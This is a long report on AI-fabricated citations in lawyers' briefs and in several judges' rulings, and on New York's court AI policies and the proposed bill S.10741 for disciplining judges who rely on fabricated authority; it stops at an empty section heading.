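In LeTennier, the other side caught the fakes, but in a California case Michael Wilner had to catch them himself. Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, was a special master, someone a court appoints to handle part of a case. Jacqueline Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm, and they disagreed over which documents State Farm could keep private. In April 2025 Wilner asked for short briefs on the question. The two sides filed at the same time, so State Farm's lawyers had no chance to answer Lacey's brief before he read it.

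In a later order, published by the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025), Wilner explained what had happened. One of Lacey's lawyers had used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another law firm. They put its research into the brief without asking where it came from, and apparently nobody at either firm checked it. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. The brief also attributed a long and very helpful quotation to *National Steel Products*, a real 1985 decision that did not contain it.

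Wilner found the brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and went to Westlaw to read the decisions it cited. When he couldn't confirm two of the authorities, he emailed the lawyers. They thanked him for catching the errors and sent a revised brief the same day without those two citations, but it still contained about half a dozen other errors. He learned that AI was involved only after he ordered them to explain.

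Wilner wrote that the episode had "almost led to the scarier outcome" of putting the fake material into a judicial order. He rejected the brief, refused Lacey's request for the documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He also noted that the hallucinations had described the law fairly accurately. That did not excuse the lawyers, but it helps explain why the brief was convincing, since a judge may be less likely to check a fake case when the rule it supports is sensible.

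Wilner caught the problem because he was curious enough to read the cases. Busy judges may not have time. One judge in the Northwestern survey, who had handled between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, thought they would be unlikely to spot fake cases or quotations unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out.

### Checks that would stop a fake citation

Anyone in chambers who takes a citation from an AI tool should look it up in a legal database before putting it in a memo or draft. If the case isn't there, they should check another database before concluding that it is fake. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find, and one weaker AI model wrongly flagged about two-thirds of them as false.

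The clerk needs to open the cited case, confirm its name and court, find any quotation word for word, and read enough to see what the court decided. A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision, will show whether it is still good law. Finding the case's name in a database isn't enough, because the search may turn up a real decision that punished someone for citing a fake case by that name. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis is introducing a notice on decisions that contain "unverifiable citations".

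The judge can then ask which parts of a draft came from AI and how the clerk checked them. She should read the sources herself for the few decisions that determine the result. New York's court system already tells judges and staff to check AI output, but a general instruction is easy to forget when a draft looks finished.

Chambers should check the citations in both sides' briefs, and in any order a party has drafted, before relying on them. CourtListener's free lookup page handles one citation at a time, but Hicks describes a version for software developers that can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Chambers should get the decisions from a database rather than from the party who cited them, since the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* supplied fabricated copies. These checks matter most when the other side has no lawyer, because chambers may be the only one checking.

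If one citation is fake, the judge should have the rest of the brief and the party's other filings checked. After Wilner emailed about two bad citations, the lawyers submitted a brief that still contained several more, and the Third Department found some of LeTennier's fakes only by going back through earlier filings. Before ruling, the judge should also ask for a sworn explanation, which is how Wilner learned about the AI outline, and let the other side respond.

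The last check should come just before the judge signs, when the draft contains everything from staff and the parties, including late additions. Software can quickly confirm that most of the cases exist, but someone still has to open the important ones and compare each with the sentence that cites it.

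## Which judges have issued rulings containing AI errors?

Two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, have admitted in writing that their staff used AI tools on rulings that turned out to contain false material. The Queens Daily Eagle reports that an Oklahoma judge has also admitted to issuing fictitious citations generated by AI, but doesn't name the judge or the case. Bot Mutiny repeats a Reuters count of at least three cases, which are probably these.

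In a fourth case, a Georgia trial judge signed an order that relied on two decisions that don't exist. Nobody has shown that the judge used AI, and the fake citations apparently came from a lawyer. Nobody has publicly identified a New York state judge who has issued a ruling like any of these.

| Judge | Ruling | False law | False facts | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julien Neals, federal court, New Jersey | Let a securities suit continue (June 2025) | Invented quotations from real decisions; wrong case outcomes | Statements the defendants say they never made | Admitted: an intern used ChatGPT |
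| Henry Wingate, federal court, Mississippi | Blocked a state law on diversity programs (July 2025) | Invented quotations from the law; one nonexistent case | Parties, sworn declarations, canceled programs | Admitted: a law clerk used Perplexity |
| Unnamed judge, Oklahoma | Not reported | Fictitious citations | None reported | Admitted, according to the Queens Daily Eagle |
| Trial judge, Georgia | Refused to reopen a divorce | Two nonexistent cases | None reported | Suspected, probably by a lawyer |

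S.10741 would cover only the false law. These four judges all sit outside New York's courts, so the bill would not apply to them, but their cases help show what the Commission would have to prove.

### Neals and the CorMedix opinion

CorMedix was seeking federal approval for a treatment for catheter-related infections. Investors brought a class action alleging that the company's directors and officers had misled them in press releases, earnings calls and regulatory filings, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals denied the defendants' request to dismiss the suit on June 30, 2025.

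Three weeks later Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, wrote to the court about a "series of errors" in the opinion. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the US Senate Judiciary Committee, later sent Neals a letter listing three kinds of error that the defense had reported (Grassley, 2025). The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made. It quoted decisions that did not contain the quoted words. It also misstated the outcomes of other cases, including rulings on motions to dismiss, the same kind of motion Neals was deciding.

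Lichtman's letter didn't mention AI. He may have suspected the judge had used it, but a lawyer whose case is still before the judge has good reason not to say so.

Neals withdrew the opinion in July and issued a corrected one in late August, in which he again refused to dismiss the suit. The errors did not change the result, but the defendants waited two months for a ruling whose reasoning they could rely on.

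In October, Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, which broke both the chambers' policy and the law school's. He blamed the opinion's release on "human error". The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* adds that drafts in his chambers normally go through several layers of review, and that this early draft should never have reached the docket (the court's official record of a case).

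Neals now has a written policy that bars law clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that the ban also covers that use.

If a New York judge had issued this opinion, the Commission could treat the false quotations from decisions and the misstated outcomes as fabricated legal authority. The statements falsely attributed to the defendants would not count, because they concern the facts of the case rather than the law. Materiality would be fairly easy to prove even though the result was right, because the false law supported the legal analysis.

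Recklessness would be much harder to prove. An intern's breaking the rules and hiding it is close to the best defense a judge could have. The Commission would want to know how an unreviewed draft went out under the judge's name. If the judge had approved it without reading it, knowing that an intern had done the research, the case against him would be plausible. If someone on his staff had filed the wrong document, he could argue that he never adopted it.

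### Wingate's restraining order

The Mississippi case began in June 2025, when teachers, professors, students, parents and organizations sued over House Bill 1193, a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. On July 20 Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law until the court could consider the matter properly.

Much of Judge Wingate's order described a different lawsuit from the one in front of him. It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, according to a later appeals court opinion described in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). They included the Mississippi Library Association and a student union at Jackson State University, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*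 (Arrington, 2026). The order also listed two state officials as defendants although nobody had sued them in those roles. It said, without evidence, that three institutions had already canceled DEI programs because of the law. It also cited sworn declarations from four people who, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist".

None of that is legal authority, so it would not be misconduct under Hinchey's bill. But the order also attributed four phrases to House Bill 1193 that the statute does not contain, including supposed bans on "institutional bias" and "critical race theory". These invented quotations would fall within Hinchey's bill as reported, and they were plainly material because Wingate was deciding whether to block the statute.

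The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on July 22. The next day the court replaced the order on the docket with a corrected version backdated to July 20. The state asked the court to restore the original as a superseded order so the public could see what had changed. Wingate refused on August 1 and called the inaccuracies "clerical".

The corrected version also cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, and attributed it to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and several nearby states. Robinson reports that the news site Mississippi Today publicly questioned the case that same month, but the citation stayed in the order.

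Wingate (2025) wrote in a letter dated October 21 that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. He said someone then posted this early draft before it had gone through the chambers' usual review, which includes citation-checking software. Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight". Oddly, the tool got the parties wrong even though the docket lists them.

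He also defended his handling of the original order. Leaving it in public view would be confusing, he wrote, and people might cite it in later cases, including people without lawyers. By "clerical" he had meant that nobody had confirmed certain information, as opposed to a mistake in the core legal reasoning or the result. (The letter twice gives the case number with the wrong year.)

Under Wingate's new procedure, a second law clerk reviews every draft before he sees it. His staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing requirement would have exposed *Cousins*, because there would have been nothing to print.

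Posting the wrong draft explains the errors in the first order better than those in the corrected version, because the state had warned the court that the original was full of errors before the court issued the correction. The letter doesn't mention *Cousins*, although Mississippi Today had raised it three months earlier.

Under the bill, the first order would raise the same questions as the CorMedix opinion: whether the judge read the draft, and what he knew about his clerk's use of AI. The second order is more dangerous for a judge, because someone who has just withdrawn an order full of fabrications and then issues a replacement without looking up its cases will have trouble denying that he saw a serious risk. The Commission would still have to show that the fake case was material, which would depend on what point it supported and whether real authority also supported that point.

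Wingate's use of "clerical" would probably not help him either. The bill, as the Post-Journal describes it, excuses clerical errors only if they are immaterial, and inventing the words of a statute is hardly a clerical error in the ordinary sense. The Commission would also have to consider how many authorities were fabricated and whether the error was repeated, and Wingate's orders look worse on both points than a single bad citation would.

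### How the judges came to admit it

Experts told The Washington Times (2025) that the fabricated material in both rulings had probably come from AI, but as of early August 2025 neither judge had publicly confirmed it.

Grassley wrote to both judges on October 6. He asked whether they, their law clerks or any court staff had used generative AI to prepare the rulings or had entered non-public information about the cases into an AI tool. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reports that he also asked the judges to restore the original orders to the docket. The judges replied on October 20 and 21 through the office that administers the federal courts, and Grassley published their replies on October 23.

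According to *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (Henry, 2025), both judges said no confidential information was entered into the tools. Wingate declined to restore his original order, but said the clerk's office would keep a copy and noted that one was already attached to a later filing.

Grassley thanked the judges for their honesty, but he called the errors "obviously reckless" in a floor speech that the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. He wasn't applying a legal test, though Hinchey's supporters may like the word "reckless" because it is also in the bill. Neither letter says that the judge knew about the AI material before the ruling came out. Under the stricter definition of recklessness, the Commission would need evidence that he was at least aware of the risk.

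The introduction to the published speech also says that the judges "approved" the inaccurate orders, while the judges say that early drafts were released by mistake. The difference hardly matters to Grassley's argument that a judge's name is on the order and "the buck stops with them", but it could decide a disciplinary case. The letters give the judges' own explanations, and nobody seems to have published an independent investigation of what happened in either judge's chambers.

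Grassley and the judges also disagree about how open the courts were. He said both judges had removed their orders without explanation, while they said they had added notices to the docket. Both accounts can be true, because a notice can record that an order was replaced without giving the reason. Until the letters came out, readers of the CorMedix docket could not have known from it that ChatGPT was involved.

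### The Fifth Circuit removes Wingate from the case

Wingate later granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law during the lawsuit. Mississippi appealed to the Fifth Circuit. News From The States reports that the state also asked for a new judge, partly because Wingate's staff had used AI to write the flawed order.

The appeals court agreed on October 22, 2026. It threw out the injunction and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case, a power the court calls extraordinary and rarely uses. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the proceedings were a "botch job" and that Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". In a footnote, he added that the court was "lucky" the state had attached the original order to a motion, because Wingate had removed it from public view.

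AI was only part of the reason. The opinion also faulted Wingate for misreading Supreme Court precedent, a kind of mistake that appeals courts correct all the time and that Hinchey's bill would excuse if made in good faith. Smith went further and questioned motive, suggesting that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. The admission in Wingate's letter concerns the restraining order and doesn't show that AI had any part in the injunction. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* attributes the trouble to the judge's own careless use of AI tools, but by Wingate's account it was the clerk who used Perplexity.

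Judge Catharina Haynes, one of the three appeals judges, did not endorse the harshest language. She joined only the last paragraph, which threw out the injunction and reassigned the case.

The appeals court took the case away from Wingate, a federal judge since 1985, but did not sanction him. The teachers, students and parents who had won the injunction lost it, and Arrington reports that Mississippi can enforce the law again while the suit continues. They can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal. Otherwise they must start again before a new judge, who will have ten pages of instructions from the appeals court on how to read the law. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

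### The Georgia divorce

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a wife asked a Georgia court to reopen the divorce it had granted because, she said, she had never received proper notice of the case. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist.

The wife pointed this out on appeal. The husband's lawyer, who appears to have written the order for the judge to sign, replied with a brief containing 11 more fake or irrelevant citations. One of them supported a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. On June 30, 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the trial judge's order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

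The appeals court suspected generative AI but did not establish who had used it or which tool they had used. The case differs from the two federal ones, where the judges admitted that AI was involved. It is also the clearest example of invented law, because it involved no invented parties or witnesses.

A New York judge who signed the same order would be in much the same position as Judge Ellery when she signed the roofer's draft. There would be little doubt that the fake cases were material, because the order relied on them to keep the wife from reopening her divorce. The Commission would still have to prove that the judge knew the cases were fake or was reckless, which would depend largely on whether the wife's side had questioned them before the judge signed.

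The Georgia case may be a better guide to New York's risks than the federal ones, because a ban like Neals's on using AI in chambers would not keep a lawyer's fake cases out of orders that the winning side drafts.

### The Oklahoma reports

The Queens Daily Eagle gives the Oklahoma case one sentence, which doesn't say whether the judge sits in state or federal court, what the ruling decided, or how anyone discovered the false citations. The case probably came to light after October 2025. Another Washington Times article (2025) reports that Charlotin's database at that time listed the two federal judges and a state judge in Georgia. The article doesn't mention Oklahoma.

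A possible match appeared in May 2026. In a social media post republished as *A federal court opinion that was about half AI-composed* (Golub, 2026), Ben Golub wrote that a magistrate judge in eastern Oklahoma had issued an opinion of that kind the week before. (Magistrate judges handle preliminary matters and some full cases in the federal trial courts.) The match is unconfirmed because Golub doesn't name the judge, say that any citation was false, or report an admission.

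He also doesn't explain how he knows that AI wrote half the opinion. Such estimates often come from software that looks for patterns typical of AI writing and can wrongly flag text written by a person. Even if the estimate is right, using AI would not by itself break Hinchey's rule. Until someone identifies the judge who made the admission, the May opinion should count only as suspected AI use.

The judge in the admitted case has reportedly conceded that the citations were fictitious, which establishes that there was fabricated authority. The bill would still require proof that the citations mattered to the ruling and that the judge had any reason to doubt them before issuing it.

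### No known case in New York

Hinchey writes in her justification for the bill that it would set a rule "before such misconduct causes substantial harm in New York". If she knew of a ruling by a New York judge that cited invented law, she would surely have mentioned it. The closest known incident is the LeTennier foreclosure, where a motion citing fake cases won some relief, but the fake cases apparently never appeared in a ruling.

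The lack of a known New York case is weak evidence that there are none, because the cases elsewhere came to light through the efforts of particular people. CorMedix had a large law firm to read the opinion closely, and Mississippi had its attorney general's office. Grassley said in his speech that if the losing party had been poor or had no lawyer, "the truth may never have come to light". Many people in New York's housing and family courts are poor or have no lawyer.

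There is no official count of these rulings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it doesn't systematically track the official action judges take over AI problems in parties' filings, and its letter gives no figures for errors in judges' own rulings. The closest substitute for an official count is Charlotin's database, which in October 2025 listed three judges, along with 118 instances in which lawyers may have used AI fabrications.

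Judges may well make fewer of these errors than lawyers do, since many have clerks and several rounds of review, and the survey of federal judges found that very few used AI to draft rulings. But judges' errors are less likely to become known. The winning party has no reason to question the ruling, and the losing party may prefer to appeal on ordinary grounds rather than accuse the judge of using a chatbot.

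Even when a party finds the errors, the record may not mention AI. Lichtman's letter described misquoted and misreported cases, and Neals corrected the errors. If Grassley had not written to Neals, the CorMedix opinion might have remained a suspected case of AI use or passed for ordinary carelessness. An appeals court could already have treated the same faults in a New York ruling as simple legal error.

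## What rules already govern judges' use of AI?

The Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence, which New York's Unified Court System (UCS) adopted in October 2025, already requires the state's judges to check whatever an AI tool produces for them. The policy sets no penalty, so the Commission would have to use older, more general rules on judicial conduct to discipline a judge who ignored it.

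The New York State Unified Court System's news release *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) describes the policy as "first-of-its-kind". In April 2024, Chief Administrative Judge Joseph Zayas set up the committee that drafted it. The committee's more than 40 members include judges, lawyers, academics and legislators, among them Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who led the package of AI bills that Hinchey joined in 2025. The full policy appears in the Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts' *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025).

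### Who must follow the policy

The policy covers every judge and nonjudicial employee of the UCS. It applies to anything they do on a court-owned device and to court work on any other device, so a judge who drafts an order on her own laptop still has to follow it.

S.10741 would apply only to judges. A law clerk who pasted an unchecked AI citation into a draft would break the policy but could not commit misconduct under the bill. The policy also covers New York City's housing judges, whom the bill may leave out.

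It is unclear whether the policy would bind a law school intern like the one who used ChatGPT in Judge Neals's chambers, because it refers to "employees" and many interns are unpaid. The conduct rules would still make the judge responsible for supervising the intern.

### Approved tools

Judges and staff may use only the generative AI products that the court system's technology division has approved. The October 2025 list included Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a few tools for programmers and translators, and the free version of ChatGPT, but the policy prohibited paid ChatGPT subscriptions. At that time, a trained New York clerk who did legal research in the free version would have been using an approved tool.

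Judge Gerald Lebovits, writing for the New York State Bar Association in August 2026, reports that the May 2026 list no longer includes ChatGPT and that the technology division has blocked it on court devices. Perplexity, which Judge Wingate's clerk used in Mississippi, was not on the October list.

Approval means only that a product is technically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task. A judge can also forbid her staff to use an approved tool. The policy describes general-purpose AI programs as "not suitable for legal writing and legal research" because they may invent citations and analysis. Copilot Chat, the main tool available to judges, is a general-purpose program, so the policy advises against using it for much of their work.

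This warning appears in the explanatory part of the policy but not in its list of binding requirements. A judge who researched a question in Copilot Chat and then read every case it suggested would go against the warning but not clearly break a rule.

AI tools built for legal research would be a better choice, and the court system has tested some. In the summer of 2024, nearly 100 judges, court attorneys, law clerks and librarians tried four of them, including products from Westlaw and Lexis. The tools sometimes gave wrong answers, but most participants wanted the court system to buy the Westlaw and Lexis products. They generally thought the time saved on preliminary research would make up for the time spent checking the answers.

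The Lexis product then passed a security review. The Westlaw product failed because it ran outside a secure government cloud, a problem its owner expected to fix by about the end of 2025. Neither product was on the October list, and Lebovits doesn't mention either among the products approved in May. The court system may handle them separately, since the policy discusses the AI features of legal research platforms and advises users to verify the output.

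### Training and confidentiality

Nobody may use generative AI for court work until they have completed an initial course, and further training is mandatory after that. Lebovits lists three required courses: "Artificial Intelligence Foundations", "Introduction to Generative AI" and "AI and Sensitive Info Don't Mix".

The policy explains that AI programs sometimes fabricate citations, so a judge who has read it could hardly claim under Hinchey's bill not to have known about the risk. The Post-Journal reports that the Commission would also have to consider any verification procedures that applied, and the Commission would presumably start with this policy.

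Under the policy, users may not enter confidential, private or privileged information, such as party names and docket numbers, into a public AI tool. They also may not upload any document filed in court, even a public one, because a judge could later seal the record. A clerk therefore couldn't give a public chatbot both sides' briefs and ask it to look for fake cases.

Copilot Chat runs on a private system, which avoids most of this problem. Lebovits notes that the private Microsoft tools also keep users' prompts and the answers for audits. If a judge used one to draft an order, the court system might be able to see her prompts and the tool's answers.

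### The duty to check, and its limits

Anyone who uses generative AI to produce a document or other content must "thoroughly review" and correct it. The policy's explanatory part adds that users must independently confirm that none of the content is fabricated.

The policy leaves the method of checking to the user and doesn't require a record of it. Wingate's new procedure in Mississippi is much more specific and requires his staff to print every cited case and attach it to the draft.

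A larger gap is that the duty covers only what the user produced with AI. A judge does not break this part of the policy if, without using AI herself, she copies an invented case from a lawyer's brief into her order or signs an order that a lawyer drafted, as the Georgia judge apparently did in the *Shahid* divorce. S.10741 would cover both situations if the judge was reckless, because it forbids including or adopting fabricated authority from any source.

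The list of requirements includes no penalties for breaking them. The policy leaves in force the existing, separate conduct rules for judges and court employees. A judge's breach of the policy is therefore evidence that the judge failed in some broader duty, and the Commission would still have to decide whether the failure was serious enough to punish.

The court system may be unaware of many breaches. The committee planned to consider in 2026 whether the courts could and should monitor how their personnel use AI, so the courts probably had no general monitoring when the committee wrote its report.

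### What the advisory committee recommends

The committee's report came out on January 8, 2026, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). In a seven-page appendix on ethics, the committee advises judges to understand AI tools well enough to supervise their use. Judges may use approved tools to help draft or edit opinions, but they remain responsible for every word and must do the legal reasoning themselves.

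The most useful recommendation is that judges and staff "may not rely on an AI tool to verify" that a case exists, or that a quotation or a description of a holding is accurate. They must use authoritative sources instead. A clerk could look up a case in an ordinary legal database, but could not rely on a second chatbot to check the first.

Elsewhere in its report, the committee lists citation checking among tasks that may benefit from AI. The two passages are compatible if software flags suspicious citations and a person then looks up the cases. A judge who read only the second passage could easily conclude that the software's check is enough.

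The appendix also warns judges not to use AI to investigate facts outside the record. It cites a rule that lets a judge consult an outside legal expert only after telling the parties who the expert is and giving them a chance to respond. The committee leaves open whether a chatbot could count as such an expert. If it did, a judge might have to notify the parties each time she asked a chatbot about the law, which would make chatbots nearly useless for research.

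All this is advice. The committee avoided calling it "guidelines" because only the court system's leaders or its judicial ethics committee can set ethical standards, but it hoped to propose something more formal in 2026.

In the report's conclusion, the committee wrote that AI tools are powerful and that using them with no basic knowledge of how they work is "reckless". The committee was arguing for better training, not defining a disciplinary offense, but if Hinchey's bill passes, someone will probably quote that line in a complaint.

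### The judicial conduct rules

The Rules Governing Judicial Conduct, known as Part 100, apply however a judge does her work. They don't mention AI. Four of the duties are most relevant to invented law:

- Judges must be faithful to the law and maintain professional competence in it.
- They must decide cases promptly, efficiently and fairly.
- They must comply with the law and promote public confidence in the courts.
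- They must require staff and others under their direction to meet the same standards of fidelity and diligence.

Suppose again that Judge Ellery bases a dismissal on a false quotation from *Keller* that an AI tool gave her. She could have found the error by looking up the case, so a complaint could allege that she failed in competence or diligence. The wording of these duties does not require proof that she knew the quotation was false or was reckless about it. As written, Part 100 therefore covers more mistakes than S.10741 would, though this does not show how often the Commission would punish them.

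The existing rules also differ from the bill in the case of the law clerk who secretly used a chatbot. Under the bill, Ellery could defend herself by showing that she had no reason to suspect it. Under the duty to supervise, the Commission could also ask what she had done to make sure he checked his work, and she might struggle to answer if she had never discussed AI with her staff.

Part 100 also covers a judge who lets a chatbot decide a custody dispute, but S.10741 would not. The Interim Policy cites Part 100 for the principle that judges may not delegate their decisions to any person or entity.

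Judges who are unsure about a particular use of AI can ask the Advisory Committee on Judicial Ethics for an opinion. New York's Judiciary Law presumes that a judge who follows one has acted properly. The committee had issued no opinions on AI by December 2025, and none seems to have appeared since.

For now, judges must reason from older opinions about how much work they can delegate to staff. Lebovits argues that a judge who asks AI for help with research or drafting isn't delegating the decision. In his view, she goes too far when AI replaces her own evaluation of the record and the law. His position is sensible, but it's one judge's opinion, and he acknowledges that uncertainty remains.

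### New York's rules for lawyers

New York has more specific rules for people who file papers in its courts. Part 161, a court rule that took effect June 1, 2026, lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it, as the New York State Unified Court System (2026) explained in a notice to the bar. Lawyers must carefully review AI-assisted papers and make sure they contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.

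Individual judges may adopt a model rule that also covers people without lawyers. Under that rule, anyone who signs a paper certifies that they have done the review, and a judge can sanction them if they haven't. The committee saw no need for disclosure of AI use because the duty to file accurate papers is the same either way.

On October 26, 2026, the committee followed this with a guide for lawyers. The guide recommends checking AI output in a database such as Westlaw or Lexis and keeping a written record of the checks, according to the Chinese-language news report *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* (何, 2026). The Interim Policy has no such record-keeping provision for judges.

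Courts have used existing rules to punish lawyers who cite fictitious authority. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court decisions on AI, describes a July 2025 case in which Judge Kimon Thermos of the Civil Court in Queens fined a lawyer $1,000 for doing so. Thermos also referred him to a grievance committee because he kept changing his account of where the citations came from.

Some legislators want to go further with Assembly Bill A.8546 and its Senate companions, S.9794 and S.2698, which would require lawyers to disclose and certify their use of generative AI in a separate affidavit with each paper. Paykin criticizes the bill's definition of generative AI as broad enough to cover spell-checkers and software that makes scanned pages searchable. He also points out that a lawyer who left out the affidavit would face no penalty under the bill, while one who knowingly filed a false affidavit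 could face a perjury charge.

None of the three bills was law when Paykin wrote in July 2026. Like S.10741, they will lapse at the end of the term unless enacted. If they are reintroduced and pass, a statute will require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, although the court system's own policy is that they should not have to.

California's SB 574 is also aimed at lawyers and arbitrators. Neither it nor the New York disclosure bills would create an offense for judges who cite invented law. The offense in Hinchey's bill depends on whether the cited law is real, so the Commission wouldn't have to decide whether a tool such as a spell-checker counts as AI.

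### Other courts

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ordered an interim policy on generative AI for judges and court personnel on September 9, 2025, and it took effect that December. *General Ethics Guidance No. 2-2025* (2025), from the state's Judicial Ethics Advisory Board, explains how judicial ethics apply to it. A judge can also ask the board for an advisory opinion. Following the opinion carries "substantial weight" in deciding whether to discipline her, which is more protection than the general guidance gives.

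Federal judges have interim guidance, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described in its October 2025 letter to Senator Grassley. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, recommends that they verify AI output, and lets individual courts set their own policies. This discretion helps explain why the Northwestern survey found such varied policies in judges' chambers.

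Binding federal rules on AI seem unlikely soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving toward shelving the judiciary's main effort to write them. The obstacles include the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI. The concern about litigators suggests that the effort is mainly about how parties present their cases, so even if it succeeded, it might do little about errors in judges' opinions.

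In 2024, the Fifth Circuit considered its own rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the result. The court dropped the proposal after public comment and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise sanctionable offense. Two years later, the court used its existing reassignment power to take the Mississippi case away from Wingate.

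The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales has taken a position close to New York's. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on October 9, 2026, describes its approach as "cautious but positive". AI may support judges' decisions but not replace them, and new tools must undergo robust testing. The statement is mainly for the senior judges and officials who choose and oversee the tools. Individual judges have separate guidance, last updated in October 2025.

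| Rule or bill | Who must follow it | Main requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Policy, New York | State judges and court staff | Use approved tools, complete training, review AI output | None of its own |
| Part 100, New York | State judges | Be competent and diligent; supervise staff | Discipline by the Commission |
| Part 161, New York | Lawyers, and other filers where a judge adopts the model rule | Make sure AI-assisted papers contain nothing fabricated | Court sanctions |
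| A.8546, New York (not law) | Anyone filing AI-assisted papers | Attach an affidavit disclosing AI use | None for leaving it out |
| Interim policy, Pennsylvania | Judges and court personnel | Use generative AI only as the policy allows | Ordinary judicial discipline for judges |
| Interim guidance, federal courts | Federal judges and staff | Verify AI output; do not delegate decisions | Guidance only |
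| S.10741, New York (not law) | State judges | Do not knowingly or recklessly rely on fabricated authority | Discipline by the Commission |

### Would Hinchey's bill be the first in the country?

New York can already discipline a judge who relies on AI so carelessly that she violates her duty of competence, and Pennsylvania's ethics guidance assumes that its judges can face discipline too. Hinchey told the Queens Daily Eagle that her bill was the country's first to hold judges accountable for harm caused by relying on AI, but that is wrong if taken literally.

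If enacted, S.10741 could well be the first state law to make a judge's reliance on fabricated legal authority a specific form of misconduct. The New York and Pennsylvania policies regulate how judges use AI, the federal courts have only guidance, and the disclosure bills cover people who file court papers.

That comparison is too small to prove the point for all fifty states. The New York committee's nationwide study collected rules on the use of AI in court filings, not proposals to discipline judges. A proper check would have to include court rules as well as bills, because in many states the highest court writes the rules of judicial conduct. A state could have adopted a similar rule without a vote in its legislature.

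Such claims warrant some caution. In October 2025, New York's court system described its AI policy as the first of its kind, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court had ordered one a month earlier. New York's took effect first, and the two policies may differ enough to justify the description. But the New York committee also acknowledged borrowing ideas from a "handful of other jurisdictions" that already had internal AI policies.

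Hinchey's claim also depends on no other state passing a similar law before New York does, and her bill will have to start again in January.

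## How would a judge be investigated and punished under the bill?

S.10741 would handle complaints that a judge relied on fabricated legal authority through New York's existing disciplinary system for judges. As reported, it would add a list of circumstances the Commission must weigh and the option of sending a misconduct finding to the State Assembly, which can impeach judges.

Suppose the homeowner from the earlier example discovers that the sentence Judge Ellery relied on to dismiss the case does not appear in *Keller v. Boyd*. The homeowner can complain to the Commission, but the process may take years and will not revive the lawsuit.

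### Filing a complaint

Section 44 of the Judiciary Law requires a complaint to be written and signed, but it doesn't require the person complaining to have had a case before the judge (New York State Senate, *Complaint; investigation; hearing and disposition*, 2014). The Commission can also open an investigation itself once its administrator has signed a written complaint. A news story about a fake citation could therefore lead to an investigation even if neither side in the lawsuit wanted to accuse the judge. The homeowner can't count on anonymity, because the Commission must give Ellery a copy of the complaint if it requires her to appear.

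The Commission has 11 members, who serve four-year terms. Under the state constitution, the governor appoints four members, the chief judge of the Court of Appeals (the state's highest court) appoints three, and the four party leaders in the legislature appoint one each (New York State Senate, *Commission on judicial conduct; membership; organization and procedure*, 2014). The Commission's administrator told legislators that the members are four judges, five lawyers and two non-lawyers, all unpaid (Tembeckjian, *Statement of Robert H. Tembeckjian*, 2026).

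The Commission received 3,363 complaints in 2025 and dismissed most of them outright, usually because the person was unhappy with the result of a case rather than the judge's conduct. It made 582 preliminary inquiries, in which staff may read the court file and interview the lawyers, and opened 141 investigations, about one for every 24 complaints. This information comes from the Commission's 2026 annual report, as reported in Powelson's *Complaints against NY judges hit all-time high for fifth year in a row*.

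The homeowner's complaint could easily fail at this stage too. "The judge got *Keller* wrong" sounds like an ordinary complaint about losing, and Powelson notes that the Commission does not review rulings. The homeowner would do better to attach the order and the decision, point out the missing sentence, and not argue about whether the notice to the roofer was late. If S.10741 were law, the homeowner could also cite a statute that defines this as misconduct, which would make the complaint harder to dismiss as a disagreement about the law.

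### The investigation and the hearing

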